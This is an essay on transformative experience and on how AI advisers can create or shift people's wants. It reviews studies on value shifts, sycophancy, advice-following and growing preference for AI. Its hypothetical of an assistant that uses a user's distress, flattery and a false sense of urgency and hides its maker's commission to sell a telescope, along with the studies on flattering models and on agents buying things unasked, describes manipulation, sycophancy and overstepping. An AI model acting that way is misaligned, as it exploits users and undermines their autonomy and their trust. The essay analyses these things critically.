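It may be impossible to explain the appeal of some experiences to people who have not had them. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, asks readers to imagine that Dracula offers to make them a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful but that nobody can understand it beforehand. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it and changes what they care about most. Having a child, emigrating and joining the army can all be transformative. She compares the chance to have such an experience to a genie's offer of a wish.

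Testimony is of limited help. Paul suspects that being bitten has twisted the vampires' desires, and the same worry applies to less sinister changes. Suppose that of a hundred cavemen who moved to the city, 95 are glad they went, and of a hundred who refused, 95 are glad they stayed. Both groups are sincere, but each judges by preferences that its choice helped to form. An adviser could report these figures accurately without helping a caveman decide whether to move.

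The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several attempts to show that people can choose transformative experiences rationally. In one, a mystery box gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. Looking seems rational even if you don't know what the experience will be like. Paul replies that people deciding whether to have a child usually want to base the choice on what their own life would be like and on values they have assigned themselves, so other people's ratings aren't enough. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book, Paul's own solution is to ask whether one values discovering what the new life is like, however good or bad it turns out to be.

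The caveman could use that answer if he is curious. If his children are far less likely to die in the city, he may also be able to decide on that basis alone, without knowing what life there is like. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), Steele and Stefánsson argue that we should see people facing such decisions as expecting their awareness to grow. This fits the caveman, who can expect to meet possibilities he has never thought of.

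An adviser could also offer him a month in the city with a guaranteed way home. He would learn about the noise and the food in that time. But if Kelly is right that a literate mind takes ten or fifteen years to train, he would have to stay that long to learn what it is like to be a reader, and his values would have changed by the time he decided whether to go home.

### Telling information from manipulation

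An adviser that can help people discover new wants could also create wants in them. Galbraith worried about firms that create the wants they satisfy, and an AI adviser could do this one customer at a time. If people's wants were few and fixed, an adviser could only recommend ways to satisfy them, and people could check whether those ways worked. If the expansion view is right and people could come to want any of a thousand things, an adviser is more useful, but it is also more powerful because it strongly influences which of those things they ever consider.

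Two checks help to tell whether an adviser has informed a person or manipulated her. First, she should not have formed the want if the adviser's claims had been false or if she had tried the thing and been disappointed. Second, she should still have the want after learning how and why the adviser raised the idea, what it left out and who profits.

Suppose Ruth, a retired bookkeeper, asks her assistant what she could do on winter evenings, and it suggests astronomy. It tells her that a good telescope costs $3,000, warns her that many beginners give up, and mentions a local club that lends telescopes. She goes to the club, sees the rings of Saturn and wants to take up astronomy. Her new want passes both checks, because she would have lost interest if she had seen only a grey smudge, and nothing about the assistant's methods would put her off.

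Now suppose the assistant waits until she has quarrelled with her sister, then tells her late at night that people as clever as she is take to astronomy quickly and that a discount on the telescope ends at midnight. It doesn't mention the club or the 10 per cent commission, $300, that its maker earns. Everything it says may be true, but her wish to buy the telescope that night fails the second check, because she would no longer want to buy it if she knew about the club and the commission.

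When the telescope arrives, she may still see Saturn and fall in love with astronomy. That want would rest on what she had seen, and she might keep it after learning everything. Her love of astronomy would then be as well founded as anyone's, but that wouldn't excuse the assistant for manipulating her into buying the telescope. The checks therefore have to be applied to each want separately.

Selection is harder to detect. Perhaps Ruth could have come to love any of forty hobbies, including a choir that costs $50 a year, and the assistant picked the one with the highest commission. She is just as happy as she would have been in the choir, so no one could tell from her satisfaction or her spending that anything was wrong. But she is $2,950 poorer in the first year, and would probably have chosen the choir if she had seen the whole list.

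The disclosure check can mislead because people often defend what they have already bought, and someone whose values have changed may approve of whatever changed them, as Paul's vampires do. It is safer to ask what Ruth would have said before she acted. Even that may not work for transformative choices, because she doesn't know enough to judge beforehand and judges by her new values afterwards.

### Evidence that AI changes what people want

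An adviser can influence people even when it tries not to take sides. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, most participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other participants read a fixed text that the same models had helped produce.

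People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift was towards self-enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power. The shift had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict how far they shifted.

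These models were doing roughly what Bau's second lamp does, and they still shifted people's priorities. The shift faded quickly, which is reassuring about people's lasting values, but a person can accept a job in another city right after the conversation, before it has faded. Someone who consults a model about every dilemma may also never go long enough between conversations for the shift to fade.

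Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found something similar with opinions. They had 616 people discuss the merits of feminism aloud with a model that argued for one side, argued for the other, or took no side. People who talked to the model that took no side also became more favourable to feminism. This might be because the discussion informed them or because the model had an unintended bias towards it. We can't tell which from the shift alone.

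*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing how people's views change after talking to a model with how views changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss a policy under conditions meant to inform them. If the changes match, the model's influence looks more like information. No such benchmark exists for personal choices, such as whether Ruth should take up astronomy.

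Flattery has a clearer effect on how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that did not flatter them. Those who talked to the flattering model became about 25 per cent more convinced they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

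People still trusted the flattering models more and were keener to use them again, just as the crowd in the fable preferred the genie. In a related experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect. But nobody told them that the researchers had chosen a reply that took their side, so the result doesn't show whether they would have kept their new conviction if they had known. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

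Frantzi and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery was linked to how people experienced the conversation, but not to changes of opinion. The two results are compatible. Nearly every conversation about feminism in their study contained some flattery, which left little variation to compare. Cheng and colleagues assigned flattery at random. People may also be easier to flatter about a quarrel with a friend than about politics.

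The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had a representative sample of 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. Even among those whose problems were rated most severe, 62 per cent said they had. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

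The headline figure exaggerates the effect, because 59.5 per cent of the people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the model's advice. Nor does following advice necessarily mean handing over a decision, since some people may have thought it over and agreed, or already meant to do what the model recommended. But the advice seems to have done them little good, as their well-being at the follow-up was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

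AI seems able to create a want for more AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between sharing an emotional experience with a person or with an AI, then assigned them to one or the other at random. After a five-minute conversation with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, including those who had asked for a human. In another study, with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from other people, but only if the conversations were personal.

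It is unclear whether this is manipulation. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it kind has learned something true, so her new preference would pass the first check. It might fail the second if she knew that a month of such conversations tends to draw people away from their friends. Ruth's telescope leaves her free to join the choir later, but a growing preference for AI could reduce a person's contact with the people who might have suggested a choir.

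*PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used it daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old statements still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and these preferences were about chatbots, not about how to live. Still, the result suggests that two years of much heavier use needn't overturn what people say they want.

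### Agents that act unprompted

In all these studies, people knowingly took part in a conversation. A personal agent with access to its user's accounts could act outside any conversation, browsing the web, sending email and making purchases without being asked.

An agent like this could bring Ruth a new idea every morning. If she came to want only one in fifty, she would have about seven new wants a year, and she might soon forget where they came from. She could apply the disclosure check only if the agent kept a record of why it made each suggestion, who paid for it and what alternatives the agent passed over. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to mistake a guess about a user's decision for the decision itself, so an agent that follows it may suggest the telescope but should not order it. If the telescope had already arrived, Ruth would be deciding whether to send it back instead of whether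 she wants one, and many people would keep it.
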